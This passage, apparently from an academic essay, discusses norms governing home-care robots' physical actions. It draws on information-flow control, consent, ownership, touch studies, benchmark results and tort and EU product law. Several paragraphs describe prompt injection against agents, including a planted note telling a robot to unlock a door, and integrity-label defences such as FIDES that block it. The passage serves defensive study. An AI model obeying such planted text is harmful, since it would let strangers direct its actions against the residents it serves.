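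If the robot cannot ask, the right choice depends on how bad each error would be. Let q be the probability that the daughter's claim is true, A the harm of wrongly taking the frame and R the harm of wrongly leaving it. Taking the frame is better only if (1 − q)A < qR. If stranding the resident is 50 times as bad as leaving the hallway cluttered, q has to exceed 50/51, or about 98%. The number 50 is invented, but any realistic ratio would depend on what the frame does for the resident, and the robot cannot work that out just from knowing who asked and with what authority.

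### Integrity labels

In computer security, information-flow control governs a program's actions by tracking where data came from and what it has influenced, and checking this before the program does anything important. Data can carry a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records how far the system should trust it.

In 1977, Kenneth Biba set out the classic integrity model, which ranks both programs and data by integrity. A program may not take in data from a lower level, which could corrupt the program, or alter data at a higher level. *SPA* (2026) restates the principle for language-model agents as a rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

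Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels every piece of data the agent takes in, carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this in a system called FIDES. Its basic integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, and any combination that includes U is U. A consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address, goes ahead only if the decision to act and all the details of the action are labeled T.

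The check does not depend on the model's judgement, so persuasive text cannot change its result. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used. Microsoft has since built FIDES into its software for developing agents, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

For a robot, the natural extension is to treat the actuators as protected destinations that untrusted data may not influence. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends something similar, in which each item of information would carry a record of its source, its authorisation level and what it may influence. Text in the robot's surroundings could help it understand a scene but could not override the user's goal. If someone pushed a note through the letterbox telling the robot to unlock the front door, the robot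 could read the note, but the note could not make it turn the lock.

Camera images are harder to label, because they show whatever people have put in front of the robot. If the system trusts the images, it also trusts any note that appears in them. If it distrusts them, the untrusted label spreads to every plan that uses them, and the robot cannot move anything. *APPA* (2026) identifies this spread of labels as a reason software agents get stuck.

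FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted data from the planner and having a separate model with no tools extract a limited answer, such as yes or no. A robot could learn this way that there is a box in the hallway, but it would need far more than a yes or no to pick it up.

### The hallway under integrity labels

If the system trusts both the daughter's instruction and the robot's cameras, every input to the plan is trusted, so the check lets the robot take both the box and the frame.

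Costa and colleagues also describe more detailed integrity labels, which list everyone who could have written a piece of data. With these, a designer could let the gripper move the frame only on an instruction from the resident alone, but let it move the box on the daughter's instruction. The robot would then behave well, but the designer would still have to decide that the frame needs the resident's permission and the box does not, because the labels provide no basis for that decision.

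Designers of software agents already make decisions of this kind. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) always lets the agent use harmless tools and requires a trusted context only for consequential ones, so someone first has to sort the tools. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, found this difficult for agents that use a web browser, because a click can do anything from following a link to deleting an account. They treat every click as consequential if the user might have an account on the site. Their system blocked all the attacks in their tests and completed 67% to 86% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. It asked the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task.

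A robot's grip is at least as hard to classify as a click, because the same gripper can close on a cardboard box or a resident's wrist.

### What requests and labels leave out

Even if the daughter has full authority, the resident agrees and every input is genuine, the robot can still do harm. The same request to help the resident out of bed can lead the robot to hold an arm gently or hard enough to bruise it. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes messages to robots that pass software checks of their format and type but violate physical or timing constraints. Where the robot puts something can matter just as much. Sliding the frame half a metre along the wall and carrying it to the far end of the flat might both count as clearing the hallway.

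Knowing who asked is also not enough for the robot to know what an object does for its owner or whether anyone can undo the result. The robot can bring the walking frame back in a minute or two, but that does not help if the resident has already tried to walk without it and fallen.

Accidents fit the model badly because nobody requests them. If the robot backs into the resident while carrying the box, the collision has no sender whose authority anyone could check. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that language models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and Microsoft advises designers to assume that an agent can do by mistake anything it can do on request. Integrity labels protect against untrusted influence, but they don't stop a robot from misjudging the width of a doorway.

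Omissions are even harder to treat as flows of information. FIDES checks its policies just before an action, so it has nothing to check when the agent fails to act. Suppose the robot notices a shoe lying between the bed and the bathroom at night and leaves it there. Nobody asked the robot for anything, and it told nobody anything, so there is no flow to evaluate under contextual integrity unless the complaint is that the robot should have warned the resident. Even then, a warning would help less than picking up the shoe.

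### Widening the information type

A defender of the reduction can reply that the information type can include all these details. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian already include the kind of action and its side effects. The type could therefore be "moving a walking frame out of its owner's reach" in one case and "moving a delivery box" in the other. The two flows would then differ, so a norm could permit one and forbid the other, and the gap argument would no longer apply.

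Costa and colleagues' formal model could make this reply more precise. In the model, a tool is a function that takes the current state of a datastore and some arguments, and returns a new state and a result. If the flat is the datastore and the frame's position is one of its variables, carrying the frame to the cupboard just writes a new value to that variable. Any physical act that changes the flat could be described this way.

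This is a workable way to represent the flat in software, but a norm that protects the resident now has to restrict which values the frame's position may take. An integrity label records who could have influenced the position, not whether the resident can reach the frame there.

Two systems supplement their information labels with rules about what the agent does. In *Trident* (2026), an agent may take the amount of a payment from an untrusted invoice if the amount is under a cap. The label tracks where the number came from, while the cap limits the payment itself. In *Parallax* (2026), the component that approves actions considers an action's type and target as well as the data behind it.

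The wider information type also blurs the difference between putting the frame in the cupboard and telling the daughter that it is there, which need to be judged separately. If one parameter covers both acting and telling someone about the act, the norm has to specify which one it applies to, so the parameter still contains two kinds of norm.

In the original theory, information types come from the vocabulary of a context. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give symptoms, diagnoses and prescribed drugs as examples from health care. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn that the values cannot be arbitrary. A message can include the force of a robot's grip, but any bruise comes from the grip itself.

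A norm governs physical conduct, whatever its parameters are called, if its verdict can change when the robot moves its arms and wheels differently but everything that anyone says or learns stays the same. The verdict of the widened norm about the frame can change in this way, so it is an action norm.

The name "information type" has some practical importance, because a designer who has to fill it in for the daughter's instruction will probably write "request to clear the hallway" and may never consider who needs the frame. A separate entry for the object and its use would make that harder to overlook. An action norm can keep the sender and the authority almost unchanged, since the robot should not open the front door for a stranger, no matter how carefully it does so.

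## The parts of a norm about physical action

Who asked, and with what authority, is only part of what an action norm has to state. To be fully specified, the norm also has to settle what the robot did, to what, how, and with whose permission. A workable list has eight parts:

1. The actor: the robot or person that the norm binds.
2. The act: what the actor physically does, including where a thing ends up if the actor moves it.
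3. The person or thing acted on.
4. The rights holder: whoever is entitled to decide about that person or thing.
5. The place and context, including the time and what else is going on.
6. The manner: force, speed, duration and distance.
7. The ground of permission: what makes the act allowed, such as consent, ownership, a professional role or an emergency.
8. What follows a breach.

Like any norm, it must also say whether the act is allowed, required or forbidden.

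Each row of the next table describes two acts that differ in only one part.

| Part that differs | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A robot built to support people helps the resident out of bed | A robot built to carry parcels does the same |
| Act | Told to tidy the desk, the robot stacks the resident's letters | Told to tidy the desk, the robot shreds them |
| Thing acted on | The robot throws away an apple core | The robot throws away an apple |
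| Rights holder | When the resident says to throw out a magazine, the robot throws out the resident's copy | It throws out the nurse's copy |
| Place and context | The robot vacuums the bedroom while the resident watches television next door | It vacuums the bedroom while the resident sleeps there |
| Manner | The robot rolls past the resident at a crawl | It rolls past at full speed |
| Ground of permission | The robot takes a half-full plate because the resident has finished | It takes the plate because it is behind schedule |
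| What follows a breach | The robot knocks over a mug and mops up the tea | It knocks over a mug and drives on |

The last row is a little different because the spill is equally bad in both cases. Only the verdict on what the robot does next changes.

### Comparison with two older schemes

In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published a grammar of institutions, which breaks any shared rule, norm or strategy into up to five components. The attributes define whom the statement applies to. The deontic is a word such as "may", "must" or "must not". The aim is the action or outcome, the conditions are when, where and how the statement applies, and the "or else" is the penalty for non-compliance. "The robot must not enter the bedroom at night, or else the nurse will switch it off" has all five. They call such a statement a rule and reserve "norm" for one without an "or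 else", so a complete action norm is a rule in their vocabulary.

| Part of an action norm | Closest part of an informational norm | Place in the grammar of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Sender | Attributes |
| Act | Always the same: passing on information | Aim |
| Person or thing acted on | Subject or information type | Aim |
| Rights holder | Subject | Conditions |
| Place and context | The context to which the norm belongs | Conditions |
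| Manner | None | Conditions |
| Ground of permission | Transmission principle | Conditions |
| What follows a breach | None | Or else |

Contextual integrity doesn't need to state the act because all its norms govern the same kind of act, the transfer of information. The table has no row for the recipient. The nearest counterpart is the person who ends up with an object after a material transfer, and that person is treated as part of the act.

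The grammar was built for conduct in general, including who may fish where or draw water from a shared canal, so it already has a place for the act. Action norms therefore don't require a new theory of what a norm is. But the grammar puts half of the eight parts under "conditions", where a robot's designer can easily forget one. Crawford and Ostrom read a statement without conditions as applying at all times and in all places. A designer who wrote only "the robot may move the furniture" would have allowed it to do so at any speed and at any hour.

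### Who holds rights over a thing

A robot can't tell from a camera image who owns a mug. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system, installed on the two-armed robot Baxter, that learns who owns what from people while it works. The system stores general rules, permissions for particular objects, and a probability for each possible owner of each object. A typical rule is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that the robot may not throw away anything that someone owns. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, "forbid" is the deontic, "trash" is the aim and "ownedBy any" is the condition. The actor is always the robot, and there is no "or else".

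The probability that someone owns an object sets the strength of the rules protecting it. If the system estimates a 75% chance that someone owns a wallet, the rule against throwing it away applies with a strength of 0.75. The robot throws the wallet away unless that strength is above a threshold the user sets. The system estimates who owns an unclaimed object from its position, its colour and who last handled it.

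It also learns from objections. As Tan and colleagues point out, a person who calls out "Don't, that's Casey's!" is making a claim about ownership, forbidding one act and implying a general rule. When someone only forbids the act, the system works backwards to the ownership with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot thinks it 40% likely that somebody owns a jar, and its only rule against throwing things away protects owned things. Once a person forbids it to throw out the jar, the probability of ownership rises to 100%. If there is also a 50% chance that an unrelated rule protects the jar, P(forbidden) is 0.7, and the probability of ownership rises only to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. (The numbers are invented.)

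In one demonstration, a person stopped the robot from discarding an object, and the robot then refused when someone else told it to discard the same object. A home-care robot would need that ability if a resident objected to something and the resident's daughter phoned an hour later to ask for it.

A rule about ownership still wouldn't protect the walking frame, because the resident may own the box, the shoes and the frame, and the rule would treat all three alike. A permission specific to the frame would work, but someone has to supply it, and the system allows whatever nobody has forbidden. The system could therefore learn not to take the frame away only after doing so once, and the resident could fall that time.

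The owner is also not always the person who should decide. Tan and colleagues note that lawyers often treat ownership as a collection of rights and duties that several people can share. If a health service owned the frame and had lent it to the resident, the resident would still decide where it stands, so the list above has a rights holder rather than an owner.

### Consent

In a home, a physical action is most often permitted because somebody agreed to it. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue in *When Exceptions are the Norm* that research on human-robot interaction has neglected consent, and they take their categories from the law on deliberate wrongs such as battery.

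| Form of consent | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The person agrees in words, directly or indirectly | The resident tells the robot it can take the plate |
| Inferred | The person is willing, and conduct shows it | The resident holds out an arm for a coat sleeve |
| Apparent | The person has not agreed, but the actor reasonably believes otherwise | The resident leans back to stretch, and the robot takes the plate |
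| Presumed | The actor knows that the person has not agreed, but reasonably believes the person would if asked | The robot grabs the resident's arm to stop a fall |
| Constructive | The act is justified even if the person objects | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |

Express and inferred consent are both actual consent, which Sarathy and colleagues treat as a state of mind. Words and gestures are only evidence of that state, so a robot can interpret them reasonably and still act against someone's will. In that case, apparent consent excuses the actor, although the act remains a wrong. The excuse no longer holds once the actor knows that the person does not consent. For example, a nurse may touch a new patient's arm to take a blood pressure reading, because that is customary, but not if the nurse knows that this patient hates being touched. A robot that had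 been told of such an objection would not be excused because it forgot.

An action norm can reduce guesswork by stating which signals count as permission. A robot waiter might reasonably take a plate when the customer has pushed it away or laid the knife and fork together, since the customer loses only a few mouthfuls if the robot is wrong. Taking a customer's walking frame by mistake can lead to a broken hip, so the norm for that should require words or an unmistakable gesture.

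A person can really agree to something but do so grudgingly. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing as the driver turns into a part of town that brings back a past trauma. The driver might have a legal defence, but a considerate driver who noticed the passenger's expression would offer another route. A resident who silently puts up with the robot washing them is in much the same position.

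A robot should not ask permission for every action either. Asking before each arm movement would be tiresome for everyone, and some questions are unwelcome. In another of their examples, a hospital cleaner can clear away a patient's empty food containers without asking, because that is the cleaner's job, but should not throw away the get-well cards beside them. Even asking whether to throw away the cards could be tactless. A norm for a robot in that room has to settle both cases beforehand.

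Consent can have conditions, and a person can withdraw it at any moment. Sarathy and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a mechanism that lets a change in consent interrupt even its automatic behaviour. When consent to share information is withdrawn, the agent can just share nothing further, but stopping a physical act immediately can be dangerous. If the resident says "let go" halfway out of bed, a robot that opened its gripper at once would drop the resident. The norm has to describe a safe way to stop, such as lowering the resident back onto the mattress.

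A robot vacuum cleaner's owner chose to have it in the house, but a guest did not, and it may get in the guest's way or clean around a visiting child's toys. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether the robot may assume apparent or presumed consent in such cases, and leave the question open. The owner's consent surely can't extend to a guest's body or bag. But people do tap strangers on the shoulder to ask for directions, which the paper gives as an everyday example of presumed consent. By the same reasoning, the home-care robot could roll past the nurse in the hallway without asking, but it would need the nurse's own permission to take the nurse's arm or move the nurse's bag.

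### Purpose and distance

People usually consent to an act for a particular purpose. A resident who lets the robot wipe their arm clean has not agreed to let it stroke their arm for comfort, even if the two motions are identical.

One experiment tested whether a robot's stated reason for touching people affects how they feel about the touch. Fifty-six students lay one at a time in a hospital bed while a robotic nurse called Cody wiped their forearm with a piece of towel. The motion was the same for everyone, but the robot told half of them that it was cleaning the arm and reassured the other half that everything would be all right. Ten of the 28 students it reassured would have preferred it not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 it told about the cleaning.

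Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found a similar preference among 163 people who watched videos online. A robot took a young man's temperature in one video and comforted him about his migraines in the other. Among viewers who saw the robot touch him, holding his wrist to take his temperature scored 7.32 out of 9 for appropriateness, and patting his arm to comfort him scored 4.50. A pat looks different from a grip, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with Cody, and the viewers were not touched themselves. The actor mattered too. Viewers found a small humanoid, Nao, warmer and more competent when it touched the patient, but touch made no difference to their view of the more machine-like Stretch.

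These results are a good reason to include the purpose of a touch in the ground of permission, so that "the resident agreed" becomes "the resident agreed to have the arm washed". However, neither experiment shows that a comforting touch is wrong, and all 56 students let Cody touch them again.

The students also responded less favourably when Cody spoke before touching them than when it spoke afterwards. Mazursky and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have startled people. Cody's announcement warned the students without offering them a choice, so the result does not show that robots should touch people first and explain later.

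Distance is part of the manner of an act, and a single required distance would suit people poorly. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020) had 40 people each walk up three times to a Nao, a 58 cm tall robot that they had raised close to eye level on a platform. People stopped 47.7 cm away on average, just inside the range that researchers associate with conversation between friends, which is 45 cm to 1.2 m for northern Europeans. The standard deviation across people was 11.3 cm, but one person's distances varied by only 4.9 cm from visit to visit. People evidently have their own preferred distances, and a home robot could learn its resident's.

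The average distance is weak evidence for cases where the robot approaches the person. In this study, people approached the robot and had to read instructions printed on its chest, so the size of the lettering may have influenced where they stopped. Other studies that Lehmann and colleagues cite found distances between 25 and 57 cm.

### How well models fill in the missing parts

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives designers reason not to leave most of the eight parts blank and rely on the planner's common sense. It tested models with 1,853 questions about first-person videos. For each question, the model picks the most appropriate of five next actions and then the best justification. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe. The questions cover safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordination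 and clear communication. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both answers right 53.7% of the time, and humans 92.4%. More than 70% of the models' errors came from poor judgement about norms, and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene.

Newer scores are higher, but they may overstate the improvement. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reused 543 of the questions in which another person is present. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action in 66.9% of them and the older GPT-4o in 56.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 53.7%, which also required the right justification. The selected questions may also be easier, since GPT-4o scored only 45.1% on the action alone across the full set.

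The researchers then replaced the fifth option, "none of the above", with an action that was happening in the video but was not the viewer's own. Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.4% and GPT-4o's to 42.4%. An action taken from an unrelated video had little effect, so the models were confusing what someone was doing with what they themselves should do, rather than just struggling with a new option.

Jung and colleagues built their own benchmark to test for this confusion. One question shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. A model chose to get ready to hit the ball, which is the batter's job, so it failed to fill in the actor correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, while the one person who took a sample of 200 scored 94.5%. In the flat, a robot that watched the nurse change a dressing might treat changing dressings as its own job too.

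Planners also overlook norms that nobody mentions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated errands. A robot could complete each errand with or without breaking a norm, such as one against entering a private room or using someone's belongings. With no hint about norms, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. A reminder of the general category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. For private rooms alone, compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%.

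Some of the benchmark's norms are debatable. Not every household expects people to wash a cup straight after using it, so a planner that leaves one in the sink has made a minor mistake at most. Breaking the norms about private rooms is harder to excuse.

Zhao and colleagues compared the effects of different kinds of help on compliance, testing only Gemini 3 Pro. Its compliance was 21.6% with no help and 24.5% with five general norms retrieved from a large database. A plain description of the relevant objects and their positions, with no norm in it, raised compliance to 67.1%, while stating the rule raised it to 70.4%. A norm that names the walking frame and gives its location will therefore probably do more good than an instruction to respect people's belongings.

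### A norm for the walking frame

The following norm fills in all eight parts. The speed and distance are placeholders that an occupational therapist could correct.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | The home-care robot, whoever is instructing it |
| Act | Must not move the frame from where the resident left it, or block the resident's way to it |
| Thing acted on | The walking frame that the resident currently uses |
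| Rights holder | The resident, and nobody else, can permit a move |
| Place and context | Anywhere in the flat, at any hour, while the resident is at home |
| Ground of permission | The robot may move the frame if (a) the resident has asked for this move or clearly agreed to it since last putting the frame down, or (b) the frame is in the way of someone who is escaping danger or going to help a person in danger |
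| Manner | In a permitted move, the robot travels at no more than half a metre per second and sets the frame upright beside the resident, within a metre of where it stood, or wherever the resident has asked. If the resident says stop, it brings the frame within the resident's reach |
| What follows a breach | The robot returns the frame at once, tells the resident what happened, and moves none of the resident's belongings until the resident allows it again |

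A report of the breach to the nurse would need an informational norm of its own.

Suppose the resident has left the frame across the front door, which is the only fire exit. When nobody is escaping, exception (b) does not apply, so the robot has to ask before moving the frame, and if the resident refuses, the frame stays. This result is uncomfortable because a fire can start without warning, and a fire officer might reasonably want the door clear at all times. The designer could add a rule that the frame must never be there, but then the robot might take it away while the resident slept. It would be better to add a duty for the robot to point out the problem as soon as the resident parks the frame across the door, while the resident is still standing beside it and can choose another spot.

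If a fire does break out, exception (b) lets the robot presume consent, in Sarathy and colleagues' terms, and move the frame without asking. But the resident needs the frame to get out, and could be trapped if the robot cleared the exit by throwing the frame into the cupboard. The entry on manner therefore requires the robot to set the frame down close by or bring it to the resident.

The second case is the original afternoon, except that the resident is asleep when the daughter phones. The resident has not agreed to anything since putting the frame down, and nobody is in danger, so the robot puts away the box and leaves the frame where it is. The robot does not act on a guess that the resident would like a tidy hallway, because presumed consent is mainly for situations in which there is no time to ask, and here it can wait an hour. Under the norm, even if the resident said last week that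 the robot could move the frame whenever it vacuumed, that permission lapsed the next time the resident used the frame. As a result, either some dust stays under the frame or the robot has to ask each time it cleans. A resident who found the questions irritating could reasonably want a looser version for waking hours.

If the daughter wants the frame out of visitors' way and the resident wants it by the door, the robot leaves it by the door, because the norm names the resident as the rights holder. The daughter can still try to persuade the resident. If the entry had said only "the owner", it could have left the disagreement unresolved. The daughter might well say that she paid for the frame, and the system that Tan and colleagues built records joint ownership whenever two people claim the same object.

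The reverse disagreement is harder. Guests are coming, and the resident, embarrassed by the frame, wants it in the cupboard. The daughter remembers the last fall and tells the robot to leave it out. Under the norm, the resident again decides, but this time the resident is also the one who may get hurt. That is defensible if the resident understands the risk, but much less so if the resident has dementia and will have forgotten by evening where the frame went. Sarathy and colleagues point out that consent is valid only from someone with the capacity to give it, and that robots working with older people have to take this into account. The robot can't assess the resident's capacity from a conversation in the hallway, so someone qualified has to do it. If the resident can no longer decide, the norm must name someone else as the rights holder.

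## Whether the law of injury and property is enough

A sceptic could accept that robots need rules about physical action and still see no reason to write new ones, because the law already forbids people to hurt one another or damage one another's belongings. If the robot strands the resident, the resident can sue, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to build better robots. On this view, a special norm for the walking frame just repeats what the law already requires.

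The relevant law is mostly the law of torts, which are wrongs that entitle the victim to sue for compensation. Its details vary by country, and the cases below are American.

### Touching people and their belongings

Battery means intentionally touching someone without consent in a way that is harmful or offensive. The victim does not have to show an injury, so the law of battery, like an action norm, applies to the act itself. A carer who strokes a patient's hair after the patient has said no commits battery, even if the patient is physically unharmed. Courts also treat an object in a person's hand as part of the person, so a carer who pulls a walking frame out of a patient's grip may commit battery without touching the patient's skin.

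Belongings get less protection, as the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) shows. Kourosh Hamidi, a former engineer at the chip company Intel, sent six emails criticising its employment practices to thousands of staff over 21 months. He breached no security, and the computers worked normally. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, which is intentional interference with another person's possessions. It cited the time staff had spent reading and blocking the messages. The court ruled for Hamidi because lost working time was not an injury to the computers, just as distress at reading a letter is not an injury to the mailbox.

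The court also explained that someone commits conversion if they interfere with another person's property so seriously that they should pay its full value. For lesser interference, the owner must show that they lost possession of the property, lost the use of it for a substantial time, or suffered some other real harm. Someone who merely sits in another person's car owes nothing. The possessor of land, however, can sue over a harmless intrusion.

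| Doctrine | What it forbids | Must the victim show damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Intentional harmful or offensive touching without consent | No |
| Trespass to land | Intentional entry without permission | No |
| Trespass to goods | Intentional interference with someone's belongings | Yes, unless the owner lost possession |
| Conversion | Interference serious enough to justify paying the thing's full value | The interference itself has to be serious |
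| Negligence | Carelessness that causes harm | Yes |

The custom of asking before borrowing is stricter than the law. The robot took the neighbour's ladder from the shared passage without asking and returned it undamaged. The neighbour could argue that carrying it indoors amounted to taking possession, but would probably recover very little even if a court agreed. If the ladder had been in the neighbour's garden, the neighbour would have a better claim over the robot's entry than over the borrowing.

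The walking frame is a more serious case, but the legal result depends on luck. If the resident wakes, tries to walk and falls, there is plainly an injury. If the robot brings the frame back before the resident wakes, the resident probably has nothing to sue over. The resident was in the same danger in both cases while the frame was gone.

According to the Supreme Court of California, the law tolerates harmless meddling with property partly because owners may use reasonable force to prevent it. That right is little help to a resident who is asleep, or who cannot stand without the object the robot is carrying away.

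California's courts still require an injury for trespass to goods, as the California Court of Appeal (2022) confirmed. The law firm Severson describes a claim by people whose computer files someone had copied. There was no trespass because the files were intact and the owners could still use them, and trespass to goods protects property rather than privacy. The gap argument depends on the same distinction between property and privacy.

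### Necessity

The defence of necessity lets people use someone else's property in an emergency. A classic case on its limits is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship Reynolds had just unloaded at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it frayed or broke. The wind and waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

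The opinion also discusses Ploof v. Putnam, an earlier Vermont case in which a boat tied up at a private dock during a storm without permission. The Vermont court held that this was not trespass. When the dock owner's representative untied the boat and it drifted ashore, the dock owner had to pay for the damage.

In these cases, permission and payment are separate questions. The emergency exception in the walking-frame norm covers only permission. If the robot rightly drags the frame away from a fire exit and bends it, someone should replace the frame, even though the robot has not breached the norm. The norm's last part, on what follows a breach, should therefore also cover damage from permitted acts.

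Two of the Minnesota judges dissented because they thought that a dock owner who contracts with ships to moor there takes the risk of storm damage, and that replacing a few ropes should not change this. A similar dispute could arise over a robot that scratches a door while catching the resident. The door's owner might want compensation, and the robot's maker might reply that anyone who lets a robot into the home accepts a few scratches.

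### Who is responsible when a robot acts

The shipowner had to pay because its crew had acted deliberately. When a robot's planner chooses to put a walking frame in a cupboard, it is much harder to find a person who acted deliberately, and the robot itself cannot be sued. The daughter wanted a clear hallway and may have forgotten that the frame was there. The engineers who built the planner had never heard of this resident.

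This is a problem for battery and trespass, which depend on somebody's intention. American tort law partly answers it by treating a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain to follow. A company might meet that test if it knows its robots regularly grip sleeping people, but not if the result came from a single unexpected decision by the planner.

Negligence and product liability do not depend on intention, but both require damage. Suppose the robot holds the sleeping resident's wrist to take a pulse reading that nobody requested, then lets go without leaving a mark. A nurse who did the same thing knowing that the resident objected would commit battery. When the robot's planner makes the decision, there may be no person who intended the touch and no injury to compensate, so the resident may have no claim. The doctrines that cover acts without damage require human intention,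 so they are weakest for acts that robots choose themselves.

If the resident is injured, there may be several people or companies to sue.

| Who | Usual basis of a claim | Example from the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robot was defective, or the maker designed it carelessly | The planner treats walking aids as clutter |
| Owner | Careless instructions or supervision | The daughter knew the frame was there and told the robot to remove everything |
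| Operator, such as a care agency that runs the robot | Careless set-up or monitoring, and wrongs by its employees | The agency never entered the resident's need for a frame |
| Remote worker, who steers the robot from elsewhere | The worker's own intentional or careless acts | The worker sees the frame on camera and stores it anyway |

The remote worker is the simplest case for traditional tort law. A worker who uses a robot's gripper to grab a resident's wrist intends the contact as clearly as someone in the room who grabs it by hand, and an employer is usually liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. But the same movement could be battery when a worker controls the gripper and give rise to no claim when the planner does. The resident may not know which was in control, so the robot's records need to show this.

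The companies are also likely to blame one another. If the care agency set up the robot badly and the planner ignored an obvious walking frame, the agency and the company behind the planner can each point to the other's mistake. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that highly autonomous physical systems need new accountability and liability frameworks. They give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ, leaving it unclear whom to blame and how to collect damages.

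The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

### European product rules

The EU's new product liability rules remove part of this difficulty, because a victim no longer has to find someone who was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover a robot the daughter bought the year before.

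*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that software, including AI systems, now counts as a product under the EU's new product liability directive. Its maker is liable without fault, as makers of physical products already were. The maker can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. Each country has to put the directive into national law, and Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

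A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable in the same way, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this liability covers injury to people, not money the agent loses. The directive also does not cover the pulse reading, because an unwanted touch that causes no injury is not damage under its definition.

A resident who broke a hip would still have to show that the robot was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker could reply that the robot cleared the hallway as instructed. The resident's lawyer would say that people expect a home-care robot to leave walking aids alone. A published norm about walking aids would make that dispute much easier to settle.

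Unlike the directive, the EU's Machinery Regulation sets requirements that a machine must meet before it goes on sale. It applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes its purpose as protecting the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property. The Machinery Regulation leaves many household appliances to other product laws, so a maker might dispute whether it covers a particular home robot.

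Annex III of the regulation contains a general action norm for machines whose behaviour can evolve and that work with some autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Putting the frame in the cupboard would probably satisfy this norm, since the robot's task is to tidy and both the hallway and the cupboard are within its movement space.

Annex III also requires such machines to be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and to keep the data for a year. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Both records exist only so that the maker can demonstrate compliance if a national authority asks. An injured resident might have trouble getting them, and they might not contain the relevant decision, since a safety system that stops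 the arm before it hits someone would have nothing to record while the robot carried the frame away.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI systems used for safety in machines. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues complained that the Act's overlap with the Machinery Regulation made the requirements confusing. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, has since simplified this by moving machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so that only a few of the Act's provisions apply to machines directly. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

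The requirements include automatic recording of events over a system's lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, this recording must help identify situations where the system may present a risk. It could produce a more useful record than the Machinery Regulation's own rule. Until the additions apply, though, a maker can sell a robot without meeting them. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) confirms that the amendment imposes no immediate new obligations on all machinery.

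European law therefore already relies on more than liability. But the rules it applies before harm occurs mainly concern health and safety, so they are unlikely to cover a borrowed ladder or a resident's shredded letters.

### China

China has no special statute on robots that act in homes, but its Civil Code's definition of privacy covers more than information. Article 1032 protects private space, private activities and the peace of a person's private life, and forbids intrusion as well as disclosure. A robot that kept entering the resident's bedroom uninvited could fall under that definition even if it didn't record or break anything. The ladder in the shared passage would probably fall outside it.

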